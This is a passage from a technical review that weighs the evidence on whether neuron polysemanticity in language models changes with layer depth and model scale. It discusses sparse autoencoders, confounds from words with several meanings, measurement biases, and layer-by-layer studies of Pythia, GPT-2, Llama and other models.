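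To test whether n-grams in an early layer share neurons by chance or because there are too few neurons, researchers could give each n-gram its own neuron, keep the layer the same width, and see whether the model can still detect as many n-grams. If it can, a shortage of neurons wasn't the reason for sharing. Testing wider models would separate the two explanations less easily, because adding neurons makes chance overlaps rarer as well as easing any shortage.

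Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, studied networks with plenty of neurons. They trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons on artificial data in 25 clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the output. The clusters resemble contexts because each input belongs to exactly one cluster, which determines which rule applies. The networks received no cluster labels.

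The researchers called a neuron *specialised* if its weights were closely aligned with the directions that matter for one cluster. They also measured whether it activated mainly on that cluster, meaning the cluster accounted for more than half of its total squared activation. The last column below is the product of the two shares.

| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised | Specialised neurons that activate mainly on their cluster | Active neurons that meet both tests |
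|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

Random weights would have produced essentially no specialised neurons, so training alone can dedicate neurons to something like a context. This happened even though the clusters were mutually exclusive, which again suggests that exclusive features don't have to share neurons. But the experiment had 4,096 neurons for 25 clusters, so it can't show whether neurons would stay specialised if the network also had to represent thousands of other features.

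Fewer than half of the active neurons met both tests, whichever activation function was used. The others aren't necessarily polysemantic, because Abedsoltan and colleagues scored only the specialised neurons for how selectively they activate. With GELU, which Pythia uses, most of the specialised neurons still got at least half of their squared activation from other clusters. So having spare neurons evidently doesn't guarantee that each neuron responds to a single cluster.

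### Do early layers deal mainly with nearby tokens?

Gurnee and colleagues' explanation assumes that early layers mostly handle short phrases and that later layers bring in wider context. In another post in the Google DeepMind series, researchers tested this by running a model on long passages and then on only the last few tokens of each. If a layer uses only nearby text, the residual stream at the final token should be almost the same in both runs. They subtracted the average stream and measured the cosine similarity of what remained.

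With the last five tokens, the similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones, falling gradually between layers 0 and 10 and then roughly levelling off. Even after layer 0, five tokens gave a much closer match than the current token alone, so the high similarity wasn't only due to the current token dominating the residual stream. But the similarity was below 1 even in the earliest layers, and usually stayed below 1 with ten tokens. The researchers call this a "soft specialisation" in local processing.

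The similarity depended heavily on the type of token. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, it was very high for most words and word pieces, lower for common words such as "and" and "the", and low for punctuation. The researchers suggest that a full stop or a common word doesn't need joining to its neighbours, so the model can start using distant text sooner. An early neuron might therefore respond to phrases at some positions and to wider context at others.

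These results support the assumption about early layers, but they describe the residual stream, not the number of features per neuron. They also suggest that the change is gradual, so if polysemanticity depends on how local a layer's features are, it should decline over several layers rather than drop sharply at 25% of depth.

The similarity rose again in the final layer. The researchers guess that the model discards distant information that was only useful for predicting later tokens and keeps what it needs to predict the next one. If so, the last layer may return to features that resemble n-grams, and the argument for packing could apply there too. It fits less well there, though, because several next tokens are usually plausible at once, to different degrees.

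### Can sparse autoencoders count the features in each layer?

The most direct test would be to count the features that each layer's neurons compute and compare the count with the number of neurons. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features, but the researcher chooses how many, so that number can't serve as the count. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses autoencoders with 8,192 features for each of layers 3, 12 and 23 of Pythia 1.4B, which doesn't show that the three layers have the same number of features.

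One could count only the features that reappear when the autoencoder is trained again from different random weights. In the same paper's tests on several models, between about 6% and 74% of features reappeared, depending on the model and layer. A low share could mean either that a layer has few real features or that the autoencoder failed to find the ones that are there.

Autoencoders also mix features differently from neurons. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), they mix features that often occur together, because they have to reconstruct the activations accurately while keeping few units active. In neurons, combining features does the least harm when those features never occur together. An autoencoder might therefore merge context features that often co-occur, making middle layers look less crowded than they are. In early layers, it might leave out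 rare n-grams if it has too few units.

A comparison between layers would have to correct for both errors, and no published study seems to have done so. The explanation depends on the number of features per neuron in each layer, which is still unknown.

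## Could the pattern come from the measures and not from the models?

The claim that polysemanticity changes with depth depends on indirect measures, because there is no count of the features per neuron in each layer. These measures can hide real differences between layers or show false ones. For example, explanation scores fall with depth partly because later neurons depend more on context, and the unusual weights of Pythia's early neurons are also consistent with each neuron representing one feature. Some biases in probing and annotation exaggerate the drop in polysemanticity from early to middle layers, and others mask it.

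### Same word or same meaning?

A neuron that activates for both a river "bank" and a "bank" with a vault may simply detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, by Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa, measures how much of the overlap between activations comes from shared words. It compares four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
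| **Different word** | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and an unrelated word |

For each pair, the researchers took the activations of a layer's MLP neurons at the last piece of the word and calculated their cosine similarity. They then combined the four averages into a *lexical contribution ratio*:

R_lex = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

S_word is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, S_meaning is that of pairs that share only the meaning, and so on. If sharing a word raises the similarity by L, sharing a meaning raises it by M, and sharing both raises it by L + M, then R_lex equals (L − M)/(L + M). It is 0 if word and meaning contribute equally, and 1 if only the word matters. The word's share of the total increase, L/(L + M), is (1 + R_lex)/2. The researchers found that the two effects are roughly additive.

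The study used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have labelled the meaning of each word. Each word had two clearly different meanings with at least five sentences for each, and 251 of the words also had a usable synonym. In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, sentence pairs that shared only a word had more similar activations than pairs that shared only a meaning.

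The table gives R_lex at five depths for four of the models. BERT and ELECTRA, unlike the other two, read text in both directions.

| Model | First layer | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

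In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.29, so the word's share of the effect falls from about 87% to 65%. The decline isn't steady in every model, since the ratio peaks a second time halfway through LLaMA-2 13B and rises again near the end of ELECTRA.

The high starting values come mostly from the input. Both meanings of "bank" have the same embedding, and R_lex is 0.71 for GPT-2's embeddings, before any layer has run. The model can separate the meanings only as it brings in context, so R_lex would fall with depth even if every layer had the same number of features per neuron.

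### How many neurons does this affect?

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for individual neurons that distinguish a word's two meanings. They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for the two meanings differed by more than two standard deviations. Under 1% of the neurons in each layer of GPT-2 were sense-selective, and the share hardly changed with depth (0.88% in the first layer and 0.72% in the last).

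Even these figures may be too high. If activations were normally distributed and unrelated to meaning, about 1.3% of neurons would pass by chance with five sentences per meaning. Only about 0.03% would pass with ten, which is close to the study's average. The highest share, 1.80%, is in layer 0 of Pythia 1B. The MLP there receives only the current token, so its neurons can't respond to meaning. They can pass only by responding to differences in form, such as "bank" and "banks", when one form happens to be more common with one meaning.

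When the researchers applied standard polysemanticity scores to their data, about 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form. This figure applies only to words with several meanings, but these make up more than 80% of common English vocabulary.

Correcting the scores changes far fewer classifications. The correction finds the 50 neurons in a layer that respond most reliably and specifically to each word, and lowers their scores by R_lex times the layer's average score. On GPT-2, it reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and 10.4% on average across layers. Even with 57% of the evidence for flagging a neuron removed, the neuron can still respond to unrelated words in the other 43%. The true share could be higher because the correction is cautious by design, adjusting only 50 neurons per word, or 1.6% of a GPT-2 layer.

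### Could shared words produce a U-shaped curve?

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In GPT-2 and Pythia 410M, 18% to 36% of the autoencoder features that were active for a word responded about equally to both of its meanings. An autoencoder with four times as many features gave similar results for GPT-2.

For the smaller GPT-2 autoencoders, the share was 32% in layer 0, 24% in layer 5, 18% in layer 8 and 29% in layer 11. The common account predicts the same high, low, high pattern for polysemanticity. These autoencoders take their input from the residual stream, not the MLP neurons, but the result shows that a measure that counts two meanings of a word as two features could produce a U-shaped curve even if the number of unrelated features per unit stayed the same across layers.

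However, a feature can respond to both meanings of a word without detecting the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa highlight one feature in layer 8 that responds about equally to both meanings of 232 different words, including "church", "kick" and "cell". They interpret it as encoding word form. But it is active on 47.5% of all inputs, and a feature that common would be active for both meanings of many words whatever it represented.

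Shared words also can't explain another U-shaped curve in the study. Activations for pairs that share neither a word nor a meaning are more similar in the early layers than in the middle, and become somewhat more similar again near the end. This could be because unrelated words share more neurons in the first and last layers, which would support the common account. It could also be because those layers have more neurons that are active on almost every input, since these raise the cosine similarity of any two inputs. Subtracting each neuron's average activation before comparing the pairs would help separate the two explanations.

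### Does this undermine the evidence about early layers?

If a measure counts meanings, words with several meanings make early layers look more polysemantic than they are. The simplest control is to count word forms instead, so that a neuron for "bank" has one feature even though the word has several meanings.

The phrase neurons in Pythia would still look polysemantic if the phrases that activate them were grouped by last word. Some of a neuron's phrases may end in the same word, so grouping would shorten the list, but the published examples show that more than one entry would remain. For example, "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no word in common, and neither is a second meaning of the other. Gurnee and colleagues also partly controlled for shared words by testing their "social security" probes against phrases like "national security".

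The problem is probably more serious for methods that group texts by topic, as *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* does. In a small comparison with a human annotator, the language model that wrote PRISM's descriptions tended to add context where the human named only the concept. A neuron that detects a single word could therefore receive five different descriptions. If this happened mostly in early layers, PRISM would overstate how polysemantic those layers are. But its results show no clear excess of polysemanticity there, so correcting for the bias would move them further from the common account.

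### Judging a neuron by its strongest examples

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly can share a clear pattern even if the neuron doesn't represent it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of unit 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

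The researchers showed annotators the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen units and 33 random directions, which are combinations of all the units. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the units and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. Across the four datasets, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to the geometry of the model's activations. Sentences on similar topics have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close to each other and share a topic. Each dataset also covers only a narrow range of possible sentences and occupies its own region of activation space, so the apparent topic changes from one dataset to another.

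The units in this study are coordinates of the residual stream, and there is less reason to expect them to correspond to features than there is for MLP neurons. The researchers looked only informally at two earlier layers, where they think the illusion also occurs, so the study doesn't show how the illusion's strength varies with depth.

In general, judging neurons by their strongest examples makes them look less polysemantic. In early layers, this weakens the pattern that the common account predicts by hiding mixing, as it did for the Pythia phrase neuron that seemed to detect a piece of a German word. In later layers, activations probably depend more on topic, so even an arbitrary mixture of neurons could have strongest examples that look coherent. This would exaggerate any decline in polysemanticity with depth. Without measurements in each layer, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

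One useful control would be to give annotators random directions from each layer alongside the neurons, and compare how often they find a pattern in the directions and in the neurons. A second would be to draw examples from several kinds of text and from the neuron's whole range of activations. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* partly applies the second control by sampling from the top 1% of activations. For a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had labelled possibly monosemantic, PRISM's descriptions cover quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. But sampling from the top 1% can still miss a feature that activates the neuron only weakly.

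### Features too rare to notice

A common feature can hide rare ones even when researchers sample activations at random. Suppose an early neuron responds to 100 unrelated phrases, each occurring once in 100,000 tokens. A sample of 100 of its activations would include about 63 different phrases, so the neuron would look highly polysemantic.

Suppose a middle-layer neuron responds to the same 100 phrases and also to French, which makes up 5% of the text. The phrases account for only about 2% of its activations, so a sample of 100 would contain about 98 French tokens and two others that look like errors. This neuron responds to more things than the early one, but looks almost monosemantic.

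This bias favours the common account, because the context features that researchers have found in middle layers occur much more often than phrases. To remove it, researchers could discard all text that contains a neuron's main feature and sample the same number of activations from what remains. In the example, the two neurons would then look the same.

Ruling out rare features would take a lot of text. To be 95% sure of seeing a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, researchers would need about 30 million tokens, and they would still have to recognise the feature among the neuron's other activations. But a fair comparison between layers requires only that researchers search equally hard for second features in every layer.

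### Composition or superposition?

A probe can need several neurons to detect a feature even when each neuron is monosemantic, although researchers sometimes treat this need as a sign that the feature is in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for athletes. A model might have one neuron for baseball players, another for basketball players and so on, so the probe would need several of them to identify athletes. They count this as composition, their term for features that are unions or combinations of other features.

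Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses the term more narrowly, for independent features that combine to represent an object, and contrasts it with superposition using the example of coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 possible objects, and a network could represent them in several ways:

| Arrangement | Neurons in total | What a linear probe needs to detect "red" | Are the neurons polysemantic? |
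|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each object | 16 | Four neurons | No |
| One neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | One neuron | No |
| An arbitrary on-off pattern for each object | 4 | Usually impossible | Yes |

If each object has its own neuron, a probe detects "red" by adding up the activations of the neurons for the four red shapes, although the network has no separate feature for red. The athlete example works the same way. If colours and shapes have separate neurons, which Olah calls composition, "red" needs one neuron and "red square" needs two. Only the arrangement with arbitrary patterns uses superposition.

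Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. A group of m on-off neurons can store m features that combine freely, or up to 2^m objects that never occur together, but not both.

For athletes, checking which neurons are active at the same time can distinguish a separate neuron for each sport from superposition. With separate neurons, only one should be active for each athlete, whereas the three Pythia neurons for "social security" are all active for that phrase. This check fails when a feature is a combination of others. A model could represent a living female soccer player with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer", and all three would be active together even without superposition.

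Researchers then need to check what each neuron responds to outside the probe's data. When Gurnee and colleagues did this for their athlete neurons, most responded to words about a sport in general, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. These features are broader than the ones probed for, but each still appears to be a single feature. Composition doesn't explain the "social security" neurons well, because each also responds to unrelated phrases.

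Mistaking composition for superposition would probably make middle and late layers look more polysemantic than they are. A model can retrieve a person's sport only after identifying their name, so broad categories and combinations of facts should be more common after the early layers. Correcting this error would therefore strengthen the contrast between early and middle layers.

### Different features at different depths

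The contrast between early and middle layers in Pythia comes from looking for different features in each. Gurnee and colleagues studied early layers mainly through two-word phrases and middle layers mainly through languages and other kinds of text. Their context probes also averaged neuron activations over whole sequences, which almost erases a neuron's response to a rare phrase.

This could make polysemanticity appear to change with depth in a model where it doesn't. If every layer had the same mixture of polysemantic phrase neurons and monosemantic context neurons, researchers who looked for phrases in early layers and contexts in middle ones would still conclude that neurons become less polysemantic with depth. The finding that context neurons are mostly in middle layers would count against this explanation, but the results for language-specific neurons in other models don't support that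 finding.

The obvious control is to use the same method in every layer. Liu and colleagues come close to this by splitting GPT-4o's description of each neuron into distinct concepts in the same way at four depths. The table gives the average number of concepts per neuron.

| Model | Layer 5 | Layer 9 or 10 | Layer 18 or 20 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.05 | 5.53 | 4.70 | 4.48 |
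| Gemma-2-2B | 2.48 | 2.49 | 2.22 | 2.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.26 | 2.42 |

(The last layer tested was 31 in Llama and 25 in the other two.)

The number of concepts changes little with depth. It falls somewhat in the second half of Llama, but no model shows a clear drop from the first layer tested to the second, or a large rise at the end. It varies much more between models than between layers.

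These results are weak evidence against the common account because the method would miss much of the polysemanticity it describes. Layer 5 may already be too late to see it, since a similar model, Llama 2 7B, joins words split into two pieces within three layers. The study also covers only the most frequently active neurons, which probably leaves out most neurons that detect rare phrases. PRISM includes layer 0 but also tends to miss rare phrases.

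The methods that treat every layer alike find no clear trend, but they are poor at detecting rare phrases. The probes detect these phrases but have not been used to make a comparable count for middle and late layers. Running the phrase analysis on randomly chosen neurons from every layer would fill this gap. If middle-layer neurons responded to as many unrelated phrases as early ones, the apparent drop in polysemanticity would come from the choice of features.

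## Does the pattern hold in other models and at larger sizes?

Most of the evidence for the common account comes from Pythia models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. In that family, the early layers have unusual weights at every size. The few studies that compare layers in newer families find profiles of different shapes, and none reliably counts the unrelated features per neuron. Larger models have more neurons that look dedicated to one feature, but these neurons seem to make up a smaller share of the total.

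### What changes as models grow?

Gurnee and colleagues tested how sparsely seven Pythia models represent more than 100 features. A model represents a feature sparsely if a probe can detect it from only a few neurons. They started with probes on 256 neurons, gradually reduced the number of neurons to one, and kept the F1 score from the best-scoring layer.

On average, larger models represented features more sparsely. This was true of programming languages and of facts about people, some of which had their own neuron only in the larger models. Sparsity barely changed with size for parts of speech and compound words, and the smallest models seemed to represent some simple properties of a token's text most sparsely.

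One explanation, which the researchers take from Michaud and co-authors, is that models learn features roughly in order of how much each reduces the loss. Parts of speech and common compounds are useful enough for even a small model to learn. A person's occupation matters in far fewer texts, so only a larger model might have a neuron for it.

*Neuron splitting* works in the opposite direction. A small model might have one neuron for all tokens in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalised for emphasis online. Suppose each of these makes up a third of the capitalised tokens, and every neuron detects its feature perfectly. In the small model, a probe on one neuron has an F1 of 1. In the larger model, the best single neuron has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5, and the probe needs all three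 neurons to reach 1. The larger model therefore looks less sparse, even though none of these neurons is polysemantic.

The capital-letters case is a hypothetical example. To study splitting directly, Gurnee and colleagues suggest trying to predict a broad neuron's activation from the summed activations of a few narrower neurons.

None of this shows how polysemanticity changes with depth. A single neuron can represent a feature and also respond to other things, and taking the best layer for each feature hides the differences between layers. The weight statistics cover every layer, but neurons that each represent only one feature could have the same statistics.

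Voita and colleagues found that larger OPT models have more dead neurons and more single-word detectors in their early layers. In models with at least 13 billion parameters, many of these detectors are already in the first layer, while in most smaller models their number rises over several layers and then falls. The difference between large and small models is even greater for neurons that detect two- or three-token sequences.

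That seems to conflict with the steady results for compound words in Pythia. But those results cover only 21 compounds, all chosen from very common word pairs, and size may matter more for rarer sequences. If larger models generally have more dedicated neurons in their early layers, the contrast with the middle layers should shrink as models grow. The OPT study can't confirm this, because its counts cover only the first half of each model.

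### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the comparison to language models with about 30 billion parameters. They looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families.

They ran pairs of similarly sized models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. Because the models split text differently, they averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenizers share. Two neurons count as recurring if they are *mutual nearest neighbours*, each the other's best match. If Pythia neuron A correlates best with OPT neuron B, but B correlates better with another Pythia neuron, A and B don't count.

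This rule has no minimum correlation, unlike the earlier definition of universal neurons in GPT-2, so some matched pairs could be quite weakly correlated. But the matches don't seem to be due to chance, because untrained networks produced very few.

The number of recurring neurons R grows with the number of neurons N as

R = c N^α

where c is a constant and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the families compared. The models range from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. Over that range, the formula gives 7 to 15 times as many recurring neurons, while their share of all neurons falls to between 14% and 31% of its starting value.

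Recurring neurons also become more selective as models grow. Dravid and colleagues measured this with vocabulary kurtosis, which is high when a neuron's output weights favour or suppress only a few tokens. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average kurtosis of recurring neurons rises with model size, while the average for other neurons stays near zero.

To explain both trends, they treat a network as having a limited budget for isolating features. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance wᵣ of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. The isolation score sᵣ compares how much of a neuron's variation comes from feature r with how much comes from everything else, using the neuron that represents r most cleanly. The network then chooses the scores that maximise

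Σᵣ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a feature cleaner helps less if it is already clean. The solution is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 for all other features

The cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β) when the number of neurons, N, is large. For example, with β = 2, multiplying N by about 4.5 raises the cutoff from 10 to 20.

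| Feature's rank | Isolation with cutoff 10 | Isolation with cutoff 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

More features now have a fairly clean neuron, and features that already had one now have a cleaner one. The remaining features are still mixed. If clean features are the ones that recur across models, the number of recurring neurons should also grow as N^(1/β), and the observed exponents would correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

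The exponent isn't a strong test of the theory, because the researchers didn't measure β separately. The growing gap in selectivity is better evidence, but it depends on kurtosis, which also varies with depth for reasons unrelated to polysemanticity. If recurring neurons lie at different depths in larger models, that alone could change their average kurtosis. Low kurtosis also doesn't show that the other neurons are polysemantic.

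Recurring neurons may still be polysemantic. A correlation over 10 million tokens depends mostly on a neuron's frequent and strong activations, so two neurons could match because both respond to French, even if each also responds to different rare phrases.

### Where in the model are the recurring neurons?

If recurring neurons are mostly monosemantic, the common account suggests that the middle layers should have the most. Dravid and colleagues checked this by dividing the depth of each Pythia model into 12 equal parts. They found recurring neurons throughout the models, but the distribution over depth was not consistent across model sizes. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, recurring neurons were more concentrated in the early layers.

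This doesn't support the idea that dedicated neurons are mainly in the middle layers, but it is only weak evidence against the common account. Early layers could contain both many single-word detectors, which are likely to recur across models, and many phrase neurons, which mix features differently in each model. The share of recurring neurons in a layer doesn't show how many features its other neurons respond to.

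Neuron 11168 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B, halfway through the model, is an unusually clear example of a middle-layer context neuron. It is a recurring neuron that responds to JavaScript. The researchers ranked functions in six programming languages by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had as many tokens as the JavaScript part of the dataset. This selection matched the real JavaScript functions with an F1 of 0.98. A non-recurring neuron from the same layer, whose strongest activations were also on JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection.

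The result makes it unlikely that the recurring neuron responds to programming in general. But the test contained only code, so the neuron could still respond to unrelated phrases in ordinary text.

### Layer profiles in newer models

The table collects layer-by-layer results for models newer than GPT-2 and Pythia.

| Model | Study | Measure | Layers sampled | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Choi and colleagues | Explanation score | All 32 | Falls from layer 1 to 11, then rises |
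| Llama 3.1 8B | Liu and colleagues | Explanation score | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 0.51, 0.39, 0.52, 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Liu and colleagues | Explanation score | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.66, 0.62, 0.62, 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | Liu and colleagues | Explanation score | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.59, 0.57, 0.56, 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | Similarity of a neuron's five descriptions | 0, 20, 30 | No consistent trend |
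| OLMo-2 7B | Avrahamy and colleagues | Median vocabulary kurtosis | All 32 | Highest around layers 15 to 20 and at the end |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* | Share of language-specific neurons (LAPE) | All 32 | 9% in the first half, 67% in the last quarter |

Using the same method, Liu and colleagues found that the score changes differently with depth in each of three models. It drops at layer 10 of Llama and recovers by layer 20, falls overall in Gemma, and hardly changes in Qwen. They tested only four layers per model and 200 neurons per layer, so small differences may not mean much, but Llama's drop is large.

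Other results suggest that this part of Llama is different. Choi and colleagues found the lowest average score at layer 11, and scores varied across layers in a similar way when they used two other models as explainers. Of the four Llama layers that Liu and colleagues tested, layer 10 has the most concepts per neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues tested how completely descriptions cover a neuron, and layer 8 did worst of four layers. PRISM found no trend in Llama, but it sampled nothing between layers 0 and 20, so it would have missed a dip there.

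These results are not fully independent, because both explanation-score studies took their text from the same two collections and predicted activations with a fine-tuned version of the same Llama model. If that model is bad at predicting a certain kind of neuron, both studies would show the same dip.

If the dip is real and reflects polysemanticity, the most mixed neurons in Llama would be 25% to 34% of the way through the model, where the usual account expects dedicated neurons to become more common. But these neurons may instead be harder to describe. Earlier neurons often respond to particular words, and many later ones relate to particular next tokens, while neurons in between may represent intermediate steps that can't be described simply in either way.

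Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 of the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly and only five random ones. As in GPT-2 XL, the explanation scores would therefore fail to reflect much of the mixing that the common account places in the first layers.

Many recent studies don't compare layers. For example, *DUNE* (2026) compares individual neurons with sparse autoencoder features at layer 13 of Gemma 3 270M. The autoencoder features score higher on all four of its tests of monosemanticity. This suggests that the layer's neurons mix features, but it doesn't show whether they do so more than neurons in other layers.

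### What could make the profiles differ?

Models differ in many ways at once, and no published study seems to have changed only one property while measuring the number of features per neuron in each layer. The only evidence comes from partial tests and comparisons between existing models.

**Activation function.** Llama, Gemma and Qwen have gated MLPs. For Llama's neurons, Choi and colleagues average the scores for positive and negative activations, so a neuron can score well even if it has two unrelated features, one for each sign. Researchers have retrained OPT with different activation functions, but they did so to measure how many neurons are active, not how many features each neuron has. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared gated and ungated neurons, but on artificial clusters instead of text.

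**Parallel attention.** Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so the earliest layer where phrase neurons can appear is one later than in a model that runs attention first. This one-layer delay is 17% of the depth of the smallest Pythia model but 3% of the largest, so it can't explain big differences between large models. A direct test would require two models that differ only in this ordering.

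The first MLP's effect also differs between models that read only from left to right and models that read in both directions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compares how strongly activations depend on shared words before and after the first MLP. This dependence increases in every left-to-right model tested. In LLaMA-2 13B, for example, the ratio that measures it rises from 0.82 for the embeddings to 0.91 after the first MLP. The ratio falls in BERT and ELECTRA, which read in both directions. However, the two groups also differ in their training task, so reading direction may not be the cause, and the ratio isn't a count of features.

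**Tokenizer and training data.** A tokenizer that splits fewer words leaves less work for the early layers, and a model trained on more languages or more code may need more neurons for them. These differences may explain why LLaMA-2 7B has a much larger share of its language-specific neurons in the first quarter of its layers than Llama 3.1 8B, although both have 32 layers and gated MLPs. The two models differ in both tokenizer and training data, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

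Dravid and colleagues found similar growth in recurring neurons in several families of vision models, but not in DINOv3. They suspect that extra constraints on DINOv3's intermediate representations during training changed how features are arranged among neurons, but they didn't test this by training a version without the constraints.

Two existing Pythia models allow a fairly well-controlled test of whether highly polysemantic neurons extend through more layers in a deeper model. The 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter versions both have 8,192 neurons per layer and saw the same text in the same order, but the smaller has 16 layers and the larger has 24. They also have different numbers of attention heads. If highly polysemantic neurons fill the first quarter of any model, they should continue through four layers of the smaller model and six of the larger one. If they are linked to joining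 tokens into words, they might stop after about four layers in both, as detokenization of two-token words did in the Pythia models tested.

Comparing the 410-million-parameter model with the 1.4-billion-parameter model could separate the effect of depth from that of width. Both have 24 layers, but the smaller model has half as many neurons in each. If features share neurons because neurons are scarce, early neurons in the smaller model should respond to more unrelated phrases, unless that model learns fewer phrases.
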